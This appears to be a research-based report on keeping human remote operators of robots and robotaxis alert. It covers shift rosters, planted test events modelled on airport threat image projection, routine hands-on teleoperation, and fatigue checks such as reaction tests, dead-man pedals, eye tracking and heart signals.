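A company with staff on two continents can move the work to where it is daytime. Midnight in Arizona is mid-afternoon in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work. Waymo hasn't said whether it schedules its agents this way. The drawbacks of this arrangement include a longer network delay and the senator's objection to agents without US driving licences. It also wouldn't cover collisions involving Waymo's cars, because the Event Response Team that handles them is entirely in the United States.

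Where night shifts are unavoidable, it helps to overlap them with the next shift. Waymo's typical shifts overlap by an hour, so fresh agents arrive at 5 a.m. while the night staff are still there. A manager could give the fresh agents the hardest requests during that hour. Aurora lets its specialists report fatigue without retaliation and take time off for it, which matters most at night. If only one person is on duty, though, they can't take time off without leaving the robots unsupported.

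### Phones, music and conversation

Most of the companies that described their workspaces limit distractions. Aurora limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks web browsing and video, and Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, partly for security.

A phone ban prevents distraction like that before the Tempe crash, but it leaves an idle operator with nothing to do. In Hart's four-hour drone experiment, people who could use phones and laptops produced both excellent and terrible results. That is a reason for caution about phones, but reading does less harm when an agent has nothing to watch between requests than when someone is monitoring live video.

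Background music is a milder option. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which music helped people detect more signals in a visual monitoring task, especially under harder conditions. In another experiment, rock worked better than easy listening, perhaps because listeners knew it better. But music could mask an alert or a rider's voice, and one operator's choice may irritate others in the room. A sensible trial would allow music at low volume between requests and mute it automatically when a request arrives.

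### Feedback and rewards

Frequent feedback can strengthen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, and that this shift was larger when they got feedback after every trial. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated.

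A weekly summary therefore seems safer than a verdict on every approval, though a missed fault still deserves a prompt explanation.

Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But target frequency still affected performance more than reward did. A bonus for catching a serious fault should therefore be larger than one for a routine catch, though it is unlikely to offset the effect of rarity. Bonuses could also encourage operators to stop robots unnecessarily unless the company counts false alarms too.

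### Caffeine and brain stimulation

Coffee can help a sleepy operator through the end of a shift, but drinking it late in a night shift can spoil the sleep that follows. Stronger stimulants are a poor choice for routine work. In studies that Al-Shargie and colleagues reviewed, the drug modafinil made pilots feel more alert during about 40 hours without sleep. Sleep loss is a very different problem from boredom in a rested operator, and the review warns that side effects need more study.

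Experiments that applied weak electrical currents to the scalp had inconsistent results. In one, 30 minutes of stimulation improved vigilance at least as much as caffeine. In another, stimulation worsened performance at the end of a reaction-time task. The reviewers doubt that the method will ever be practical, and an employer could hardly require it.

### How airports plant threats

A planted test event is a realistic problem that the company already knows the answer to. Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of roughly 1% to 4% of real passengers' bags. The screener decides as usual, then immediately learns that the threat was artificial and whether they caught or missed it. With this system, screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and each screener's performance can be measured.

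Laboratory experiments show that planting targets can improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary trials raised detection in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%. False alarms did not increase significantly, but they were so rare throughout that a small increase would have been hard to see.

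The planted targets only helped people find similar targets. When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that when one kind made up most of the planted targets, people looked first at shapes similar to it but didn't search more of the display, which may explain why. An operator who regularly gets planted school buses might therefore get better at noticing school buses but not fallen cables.

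Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A company that can have a second person check its most dangerous requests should not assume that planted events are an adequate replacement.

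Planted targets were also much more frequent in the student experiments than at airports. In the first experiment, they appeared in a sixth of all trials and raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Planting a threat in one bag out of 40 may have a smaller effect.

### What planted events measure

The case for using planted events as a measurement is stronger. Buser analysed about 1.2 million of them from 728 screeners at one airport, along with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted threats were also more likely to catch the real items.

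One screener's score is unreliable until it includes enough events. Reliability is how closely people's scores on one set of events match their scores on another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. At this airport, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well, shows how many more events that takes:

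**new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]**

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the new number of events divided by the current number. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a *k* of about 1.7, or roughly 170 events. The number of events needed can also grow over time. After four years the airport needed 205 events to reach even 0.7, probably because most screeners had become good at the test and their scores had become similar. Buser suggests replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year.

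Planted images that look artificial are another weakness. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners with images from a large European airport, where about one planted image in six looked artificial. Threats that lined up badly with the other objects were easier to find. They estimated that without this clue, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect on the average was small, but an operator who learns to spot fakes is practising that instead of detecting real events.

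### Planting events in a robot queue

A company that wants to try this with help requests could proceed as follows.

1. List the faults that would do most harm if an operator missed them, such as a path that crosses a fire hose. Include several versions of each, because the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of fault.
2. Build the requests from recordings. Waymo already trains its agents with playback of real events. Real recordings with a known answer avoid most of the artificial look that comes from pasting an object into a scene.
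3. Cut the connection between the planted request and every live robot, so that no answer can move one.
4. Insert the requests at unpredictable times, but withdraw one immediately if a real robot is waiting. Include some harmless scenes too, so that the company can measure false alarms.
5. Tell the operator straight after the answer that the request was planted, and show what they caught or missed.
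6. Keep the results separate from real requests, and use them for coaching until there are enough to judge a person fairly.

Each operator in the invented fleet handles 40 easy requests a day. Adding one planted fault a day would raise the share of requests with a fault from 1% to about 3.4%. Collecting 100 results for one operator would take 100 shifts, but 50 operators together would produce 100 results in two days. The company could therefore find out which faults its whole team misses long before it could rank individual operators.

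Remote monitoring needs a different method, because replacing a live feed with a recording would leave a real robot unwatched. The recording has to appear on an extra screen tile instead, which adds to the operator's load. The tile also has to stay on screen all the time and show recordings that match the current weather and daylight, or operators would be able to tell that they were being tested.

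### Bainbridge's warning about trust

Bainbridge warned that faking computer failures would destroy operators' trust. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. An operator who distrusts every proposal from a robot would have the same double workload.

Planted requests avoid the worst version of this problem, because no live robot fails. Airports similarly add a false threat to the image of a bag and leave the scanner working properly. But a planted request that contains a bad plan still makes the robot look less reliable than it is. The company can reduce this effect by revealing each test at once and regularly telling operators how often real proposals are wrong. It can also plant unusual scenes in which the robot sensibly asks a question, rather than ones in which it proposes something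 foolish.

Some loss of trust may be unavoidable. The student experiments suggest that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so an operator who completely discounted them might get no benefit. However, the students learned after each planted trial that the target had been planted, and they still improved on the other trials. This suggests that a company can be open about its tests without making them useless. If operators start rejecting more good proposals after the tests begin, the company has planted too many tests.

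### A roster for one operator

The roster below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole. It assumes a day shift at a centre that both monitors robots and answers help requests, with a colleague always free to take over a post. The operator watches six feeds, five live and one recorded, which is within the range of five to seven that people handled best in the Coventry experiment. Monitoring periods last 30 minutes, and breaks follow May Mobility's pattern.

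| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 08:00–08:15 | Handover from the night shift |
| 08:15–09:30 | 30 minutes of monitoring, then 45 of help requests |
| 09:30–09:40 | Break away from the desk |
| 09:40–10:55 | 30 minutes of monitoring, then 45 of help requests |
| 10:55–11:05 | Break |
| 11:05–12:20 | 30 minutes of monitoring, then 45 of help requests |
| 12:20–12:50 | Lunch |
| 12:50–14:05 | 30 minutes of monitoring, then 45 of help requests |
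| 14:05–14:15 | Break |
| 14:15–15:30 | 30 minutes of monitoring, then 45 of help requests |
| 15:30–15:40 | Break |
| 15:40–16:15 | Incident reports and review of missed test events |
| 16:15–16:30 | Handover to the evening shift |

One planted request arrives at a random point during the 225 minutes of help requests. If requests come in much faster than normal, the supervisor brings the next break forward and calls in a reserve operator.

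The operator spends 6.25 hours a day at a live post, so staffing one post around the clock takes about 3.8 shifts a day (24 ÷ 6.25). With Tesla's 7.5 hours in the seat, it would take 3.2, so this roster needs about 20% more staff for the same cover. For a night shift, a cautious manager might cut each monitoring period to 20 minutes, but that figure is a guess because neither of Buser's tests was designed to compare watch lengths at night.

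## Giving fallback operators routine hands-on work

Planted events can test whether an operator notices a fault, but they don't give practice at steering a robot or picking up a dropped can. Operators can get that practice if the company also has them control real robots as an ordinary part of the job. They then wouldn't face an emergency with skills they hadn't used in months, and the work might also keep them alert. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift for this reason.

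Bainbridge also thought skill mattered to the operators themselves, because skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. She cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which people whose work was more varied reported a greater feeling of achievement. This is only a correlation, but it should interest a company that struggles to keep staff on a dull night shift.

### Ten minutes of manual control

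Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor automation better after a short return to manual control. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, people flew a simulated aircraft while watching for automation failures, this time in an engine-monitoring task. They did this for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

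All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last for the rest of a shift.

The participants took back the same task they then monitored, so the experiment doesn't show that driving one robot makes an operator better at watching another. Because it lasted only 90 minutes, too short for a skill to fade, it is evidence only about attention.

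The value of intermittent manual control now looks less certain than it did to Farrell and Lewandowsky, who treated it as well established and built a computer model to explain it in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. In a later experiment, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave 27 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation, and compared them with 27 students who had none. Detection and response times improved during the manual periods, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may have been too short, or the 1996 result may not be very robust.

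The effect may also have been too small for Jones to detect. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work. The average benefit was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) on measures such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures. At that size, a typical person using adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it, but a simple comparison of two groups of 27 would detect the benefit only about one time in five. The average also covers systems that gave people extra help when they were busy, so it doesn't measure the effect of periods of manual work alone.

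There is even less evidence about skill. None of the 35 studies measured long-term retention, and only two tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. The best reason to expect hands-on work to preserve skill is still the finding that pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately by hand.

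Varied experience may also help people understand the automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes an experiment by Ryser with trainee operators of a simulated methanol plant. Trainees who had worked with varying amounts of automation understood its role better than those who had worked mostly by hand or mostly with high automation.

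### Jobs that already include hands-on control

Staff at Astro Robotics in Manila look after robot arms that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Bloomberg's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* describes the robots, made by the Tokyo company Telexistence, as largely autonomous, with a remote pilot for when the software fails or an item is out of place. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) put the number of Astro staff doing this work at just over 30. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, extracted from a report by the news site Rest of World, later put it at around 60, covering over 300 stores day and night. When a robot drops a can, one of these workers may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover it.

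According to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes the same report, the workers intervene about 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino teleoperators fuel Japan’s retail AI boom* adds that each operator manages up to 50 robots. If every robot needed a person for 4% of its working time, 50 robots would keep two people busy on average. The 4% may be a share of the items handled, or operators may usually manage far fewer than 50 robots.

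Either way, these operators probably take control often. If each of the 300 stores needed help just once a day, the 60 operators would average five interventions each per day. While that continues, they are unlikely to lose the skill through disuse. But Slashdot notes that their work also trains the AI meant to replace them. As the AI learns to recover dropped cans, the company may have to arrange the practice that operators now get on the job.

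The need for training data can be a reason to give operators hands-on work. University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* describes workers at IO-AI Tech, a startup near Shenzhen, who wear headsets and motion-tracking gear to control humanoids intended for factories and convenience stores. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026 but most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. Demonstrating tasks for robots is therefore probably a more common job now than stepping in when they fail.

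One such worker in Beijing spoke to the Chinese technology site TMTPost for *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026). The collector controls a robot through a headset, mostly to fold towels and boxes, and rests for 15 minutes after every 45. After more than half a year, the collector has developed a feel for the robot. For example, some movements fail with the hand turned one way but work easily with it turned the other, because the robot's joints have a limited range. The collector said that nobody could learn this from documents alone. Bainbridge similarly argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use. A fallback operator would need the same knowledge when a robot gets stuck.

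In other cases, remote control is part of the service that customers buy. 1X has offered owners of its NEO home humanoid scheduled sessions in which a remote expert guides the robot through a chore it hasn't learned. Vay's remote drivers in Las Vegas bring rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. Little public information exists about how much of a shift these operators spend in control, and promotional videos don't help much. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from humanoid makers and found that five did not state whether the robot was acting by itself and none indicated when a person was steering.

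Delivery companies could let operators drive some difficult stretches even when the software could manage them. Rojas reports that interventions tend to cluster at crosswalks, construction zones and sudden obstacles, so operators would practise in the kinds of places where they most often have to intervene.

### Sharing operators between fleets

A company could also have one pool of operators serve several fleets, but this adds less practice than it seems to. In the invented fleet of 500 robots and 50 operators, each operator takes direct control once every 100 days after the software improves. If three identical fleets combine their staff, the numbers of events and operators both triple, so each operator still takes control only once every 100 days.

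Pooling helps if the combined operation needs fewer people per robot, or if one of the fleets is less reliable. Suppose the 50 operators have time to take on 100 older robots, each of which needs direct control once every 20 days. Direct control is then needed five more times a day, on top of the existing once every two days, and each operator's average gap between turns falls to about nine days (50 ÷ 5.5). The practice is useful only if the two kinds of robot have similar controls and fail in similar ways. An operator who spends most of the week freeing stuck sidewalk robots may still be out of practice at recovering a robot arm.

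### Pouring the same cup of coffee

The main weakness of routine work is that it may give operators more practice at what they already do well. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Fernando Flores, a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. This presumably makes him very good at pouring coffee and may give him a general feel for the arm, but it prepares him poorly for a cup that has tipped over into the machine.

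Data collection can leave out the most useful practice, which is recovering from mistakes. Another worker interviewed by TMTPost, who folded clothes with handheld grippers, had to restart the recording whenever a garment slipped, which is often the point where a fallback operator has to take over. Companies could record recoveries as well, starting with a towel on the floor or a half-crushed box. These recordings should also help the robot learn what to do after a mistake. The Beijing collector expects the tasks to become more complex and targeted as the robots improve, which would make them better practice.

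A lot of data work doesn't involve controlling a robot. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India who wear cameras while doing their normal jobs. TMTPost interviewed a collector in Guangzhou who had spent several months demonstrating chores without seeing a robot at work. A manager shouldn't count these hours as practice for direct teleoperation. The log should record which robot the operator controlled, which controls they used, and whether anything went wrong.

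Steering practice also wouldn't help agents who never steer, such as Waymo's and Motional's. They could instead make some decisions without the robot's help, so that they don't spend every day just approving its plans. For two of the 40 easy requests that an operator in the invented fleet handles each day, the software could hide its proposed plan until the operator has chosen a path. The robot would still check that path before moving. Nobody appears to have tested this with fallback operators.

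### Late answers, switching and dizziness

An operator driving one robot can't immediately help another. Suppose operators spend a quarter of each shift on hands-on tasks that take ten minutes and can't safely be interrupted. With one operator on duty, a quarter of urgent calls arrive during such a task, and those calls wait five minutes on average. With three operators who schedule these tasks independently, all three are busy at once only about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Routine hands-on work is therefore much easier to add at a large centre than on a night shift with one person.

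Changing tasks is itself disruptive. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which students played *Tetris*, sometimes with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Switching the aid either on or off disrupted their play. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so some may have come at bad moments. A company can reduce this problem by letting operators choose when to start a hands-on task within, say, a two-hour window.

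Choosing when to do the work may also make it feel less like a punishment. In the 1996 experiment, a spell of manual work helped even when only the people who were weaker at monitoring had to do it. But across the studies Johnson reviewed, changes triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and sometimes annoyed people. It is probably better to give everyone regular hands-on work and arrange extra coaching privately for those who need it.

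Direct control may also be less safe than leaving the robot to its software, although Tesla's three remote-driving crashes aren't enough evidence to tell. A company should not take that risk with passengers just to keep its staff in practice. Operators can instead drive empty vehicles in a closed yard or handle expendable goods.

Software can also help protect against accidents while a person is in control. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulated robot-arm experiment by Li and colleagues. People moved the arm with hand controllers while software helped them avoid collisions and follow a path. Performance was generally best, and workload lower, when both the person and the software could change the amount of help. For practice, the software should prevent collisions but let the operator control as much of the path as possible.

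Long sessions of direct teleoperation are physically tiring. The Beijing collector's arms get sore from holding them up, and the leader of a collection team in Jiangsu told TMTPost that some people can't tolerate a headset for an hour, while others are fine all day. Several members of that team left because of dizziness. These are individual accounts from people who do the work for most of the day, so they don't show how common such problems would be in short sessions. They are still a good reason to test new operators on the equipment before relying on them in emergencies, and to offer a screen and joystick where the task allows.

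### A schedule with reserved cover

How much hands-on work operators need depends on whether the company wants to preserve their skill or their attention. One 45-minute session a week might be enough to keep a skill in use. For the 50 operators in the invented fleet, that would take 37.5 hours a week in total, about 2% of their paid time if each works 40 hours. To copy the 1996 experiment's effect on attention, operators would have to do ten minutes of manual work after about every 40 minutes of monitoring, which would take a fifth of their time. Since Jones found no lasting benefit from shorter periods of manual work, the weekly session for skill is the better place to start. Ordinary breaks and rotation are a cheaper way to protect attention.

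Routine hands-on work makes most sense when three conditions hold:

- It uses the same controls as a real intervention and includes recoveries as well as smooth runs.
- A mistake during the session would do little harm.
- Somebody else is free to answer urgent calls.

The schedule below is an untested example for a team of four operators, A to D. Each block lasts 45 minutes, with a 15-minute break after it.

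| Block | Hands-on work | Help requests | Urgent calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B and C | D |
| 2 | B | C and D | A |
| 3 | C | D and A | B |
| 4 | D | A and B | C |

One round takes four hours and gives each operator one hands-on session. A company that wants weekly practice needs to run only one round a week, and on other days the hands-on operator can answer ordinary requests. A second team starts half an hour later, so the two teams never take a break at the same time.

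The operator on urgent calls can review incident reports while waiting, but does nothing that would be hard to drop. A second urgent call goes to one of the two people answering requests. The hands-on operator helps only after safely stopping their own robot. Each operator moves to urgent calls after the hands-on session and a break, while the controls are still familiar. Anyone who feels dizzy after using a headset should swap with a colleague.

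When ordinary requests pile up, the supervisor can cancel an operator's hands-on session and have them help clear the queue. The supervisor should then rebook the session within the week, or the busiest operators will get the least practice.

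## Monitoring whether an operator is alert and ready

Breaks, planted tests and hands-on sessions make operators more likely to be alert, but scheduling them doesn't show a manager whether an operator is alert at a given moment. The available checks are all indirect, using measures such as answers, reaction times or blinks as signs of the operator's state. They can also miss the relevant state, as when a check for sleepiness is used on an operator who is wide awake but disengaged.

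### Asking the operator

The simplest check is to ask operators whether they are fit to work, which works better if they know what to look for in themselves. Aurora requires all its remote specialists to complete training in managing fatigue, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). In its own letter to Senator Markey, May Mobility describes a questionnaire that staff complete before every shift, including whether they are well rested and sober. A site manager then judges whether each person is fit to work. During the shift, anyone who reports being too tired, or whom a manager judges too tired, immediately stops supporting live vehicles.

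An operator who is asked before a shift whether they are alert and ready is partly predicting, because they don't yet know how they will feel in the seventh hour. Asking later also has problems. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* that a questionnaire interrupts the task, so researchers usually wait until the end to give it, and that people's judgments of themselves are biased.

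The consequences of admitting fatigue matter as much as the wording of the question. May Mobility does not discipline operators when it removes them for fatigue. Tesla told the senator that operators who report fatigue need not continue, but also that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal and possibly dismissal. Tesla may intend to punish only people who hide their fatigue, but an operator who isn't sure how the company will react has a reason to keep quiet.

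### Reaction-time tests

In the psychomotor vigilance task, signals appear on a screen at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds, and a person presses a button as soon as they see each one. Lack of sleep makes attention unstable, so a tired person gives many normal responses and some very slow ones, called lapses. The score is usually the number of lapses, often defined as responses slower than 500 milliseconds. The standard test lasts ten minutes, but workplaces often prefer a three-minute version. For the shorter version, *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients* counted any response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse.

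Researchers disagree about whether a three-minute psychomotor vigilance test can replace the longer version. *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* used the short test on hospital staff and cites earlier work that judged it acceptably accurate. But in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022) gave both versions to 83 healthy adults every two hours through several days of lost sleep and recovery, and found that the results did not agree closely enough for the short test to replace the long one.

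Ordinary shifts are harder to assess than severe sleep loss. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, gave the three-minute test to 38 controllers before and after a shift, and to 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. The controllers slowed from 379 to 401 milliseconds on average and the trainees got faster, but neither change was statistically significant. Depending on the group, only 33% to 55% of individual results moved in the expected direction. Some trainees may have improved through practice, and some people may have been as alert at the end as at the start, so one test per shift is weak evidence of any one person's alertness.

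A company can still use the test to catch people who arrive badly short of sleep. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) describes air-ambulance crews who tested themselves at several points in their duty schedule and failed if they made 12 errors, counting both lapses and early presses. In *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, intensive-care nurses took the test before a shift and after 4, 8 and 12 hours. That timetable would fit Aurora's 12-hour shifts. Nobody can take the test while watching live robots, but an operator waiting for help requests could. However, a disengaged operator might pass just because the three-minute test gives them something to do.

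### Pedals and buttons in train cabs

Train cabs have a simpler check. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* describes the dead man's handle or pedal, which the driver holds in place. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. Other devices require repeated presses. In the traditional Chinese system described in *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains*, the driver must press a pedal at least every 30 seconds. If the driver misses a press, an alarm sounds, and the train brakes to a stop unless the driver presses the pedal within seven seconds.

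Devices that require a train driver to keep repeating a small movement are good at detecting a driver who has collapsed but poor at detecting one who has stopped paying attention. The driver makes the same movement thousands of times, whatever is happening on the track, so it becomes a habit that can continue without thought. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites early experiments and railway studies in which drivers kept operating such devices correctly while their vigilance and awareness of the situation declined.

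Bosch's team also ran their own experiment with 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six others on a real train, on a line closed to other traffic. Each person drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task with spoken numbers, and drove for another 15 minutes. The table gives average results for the two drives. Breathing and heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies) are in standard deviations from each driver's own average.

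| Measure | Expected change | Simulator | Real train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, 1 to 9 | Up | 3.2 → 5.5 | 2.2 → 3.3 |
| Missed dead-man reminders | Up | 0.47 → 0.43 | Not recorded |
| Time to report an orange target | Up | 4.5 s → 3.7 s | 11.7 s → 3.5 s |
| Heart-rate variability | Up | −0.35 → 0.32 | −0.31 → 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | Down | 0.09 → −0.08 | 0.13 → −0.11 |

The simulator drivers felt sleepier on the second drive but didn't miss more reminders than on the first. They also reported the targets beside the track sooner, perhaps because they now knew what to look for. None of these changes was statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't establish that drivers kept pressing out of habit, but it gives no reason to trust the presses as a measure of fatigue.

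A remote operator could press an "I'm still here" button without watching the robots. A better prompt would ask something that only a person watching could answer, such as which robot is waiting at a crossing, although each question takes attention from the other robots. For remote driving, a control that the operator must hold down is still worth having because it can stop the robot if the operator faints.

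### Eyelids and gaze

Cameras can monitor operators directly for signs of sleep. *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness*, a paper on car-safety ratings, cites research linking eye closures longer than half a second to driving risk. It also warns that a simple system can misclassify a yawn or squint as a long eye closure, and that drivers won't accept many false alerts. Cameras should work better at a desk with steady lighting than in a train cab, where glare, tunnels and vibration interfere.

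Disengagement is harder to detect because the person's eyes are open. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish it from low vigilance. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. When the autopilot made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. These changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers assumed that longer waits would cause disengagement and that vigilance would fall during the session.

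After longer waits, people moved their eyes less, looked at each spot for longer and responded more slowly. Later in the session, they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyes also seemed to open less widely, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between people.

Eye measurements from the preceding few seconds predicted slow responses with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of trials in which people gave no answer, the failures a fleet manager would most want to predict. Responses did not slow over the session, so the extra blinking did not coincide with slower work overall. The two eye patterns may help researchers tell the states apart, but a manager who removed operators on this evidence would be wrong almost half the time.

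*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that uses gaze data to help robot operators label why their attention shifted. In its first test, 12 people from a university campus, none of them working operators, watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, with three camera views of each. The software then replayed moments when their gaze had jumped between views and prompted them to explain why they had left one for the other. Each person labelled five to eight jumps unaided and five more with suggestions from a language model, which also grouped the reasons into patterns for the person to correct.

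People tended to look at the other robot more when it was handling an object than when it was driving or idle. If working operators do the same, they may overlook a robot that is stuck and motionless. Some participants discovered that they stopped watching when a scene became predictable, which would be useful for an operator to know. But one participant couldn't tell whether the replay had revived a memory or created a false one, and the researchers could not independently check the reasons participants gave.

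Attune doesn't measure alertness. The researchers asked people to talk aloud during the video to keep them from losing focus, so the test could not show attention fading naturally. The tool is better suited to training and screen design than to deciding who is fit to continue a shift.

### Heart and brain signals

When the body is less aroused, breathing usually slows and heart-rate variability rises. Both changes appeared in Bosch's simulator and on the real train, and chest sensors can record them without interrupting work, so they are worth further study. But every driver did the tiring task, so the changes might have come from sitting still for an hour. Electrical brain activity, skin response and blink length showed no clear sign of fatigue. Equipment often failed on the real train, where vibration and overloaded connections left usable blink data from only three of the six drivers.

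The air traffic study combined five readings from a wristwatch, including heart rate and breathing, into one index. The index moved in the expected direction in 68% to 80% of cases, more often than the reaction test did. The change in the index was statistically significant for trainees but not for working controllers. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of each person's vigilance, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. They took readings only before and after work, and did not test how often the index would give false warnings during a shift.

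The index fell after these fairly monotonous sessions, which the researchers interpret as falling arousal, but they would expect it to rise under stress. Monitoring software would therefore need to warn of low readings to catch a bored operator and of high readings to catch one overwhelmed by a blackout.

The most impressive figure comes from brain recordings. Sebastiani and colleagues recorded 13 students during ten-minute reaction tests, then professional air traffic controllers during 45-minute simulations. The paper gives the number of controllers as ten in one place and fourteen in another. Its best model classified the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and two electrodes did only slightly worse than the full set. But because real lapses are rare, an error rate of at least 16% could make most warnings false. Similar brain measures failed in Bosch's drivers, which is another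 reason for caution.

### Performance on the job

Good work is the most relevant sign that an operator is alert, but a quiet shift produces little work to measure. Systems in cars can infer drowsiness from steering and braking. *Graph-Based Recognition of Simulated Train-Driver States From Facial and Upper-Body Keypoints* (2026) notes that this works poorly in trains, because drivers use buttons and levers only occasionally. A robot operator who receives no requests provides even less to measure.

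Managers at May Mobility observe remote operators during live shifts, and the company also records the operators' screens. Live observation can reveal that someone is slumped in a chair, but not that someone looking at the right screen is thinking about something else. Planting test events and comparing response times after long and short waits come closer to measuring attention.

Tesla told the senator that its internal software has "fail-safes to detect and address inattentiveness or distraction". Tesla did not disclose what the software measures, how often it is wrong or what happens after a detection. A regulator or customer judging such a system should ask how often it misses inattention and how many false warnings it gives per shift, measured on operators doing real work.

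### What to do after a warning

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Uber had cameras, for example, but nobody was watching them. The response also has to suit the operator's current task. Nobody has tested the suggestions in the table.

| Operator's task | After one warning | After no reply, or a second warning soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for requests | Prompt the operator and pause new requests | Remove the operator from the queue and call a supervisor |
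| Watching live video | Prompt the operator and alert a colleague | Hand over the feeds, or bring the robots to a safe stop if nobody is free |
| Answering a request | Hold the answer until a colleague confirms it | Give the request to someone else |
| Driving a robot | Slow the robot | Stop it in the nearest safe place |

Pausing requests to an operator causes little disruption at a large centre, because colleagues can take them. Zoox can also transfer sessions to another centre when one centre's staff are too busy. During a handover, the robot should stay still or keep to its own safe behaviour until the new operator understands the scene.

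Stopping the robot is the last resort because a stopped robot can itself be a hazard, for example on a level crossing, and there may be nobody fit to restart it. The Chinese high-speed trains have the second problem, since most run with a single driver and braking does not make a drowsy driver fit to continue. A company with one operator on duty at night therefore needs someone else on call.

### False warnings and fair objections

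Suppose a camera system wrongly flags 1% of the minutes in which an operator is alert. An operator who stays alert for 7.5 hours in the seat would get four or five false warnings a shift. That might be tolerable if each warning is a brief prompt, but not if it ends the operator's shift. Automatic responses should be milder when the evidence is weaker, and a person should make any decision to end a shift.

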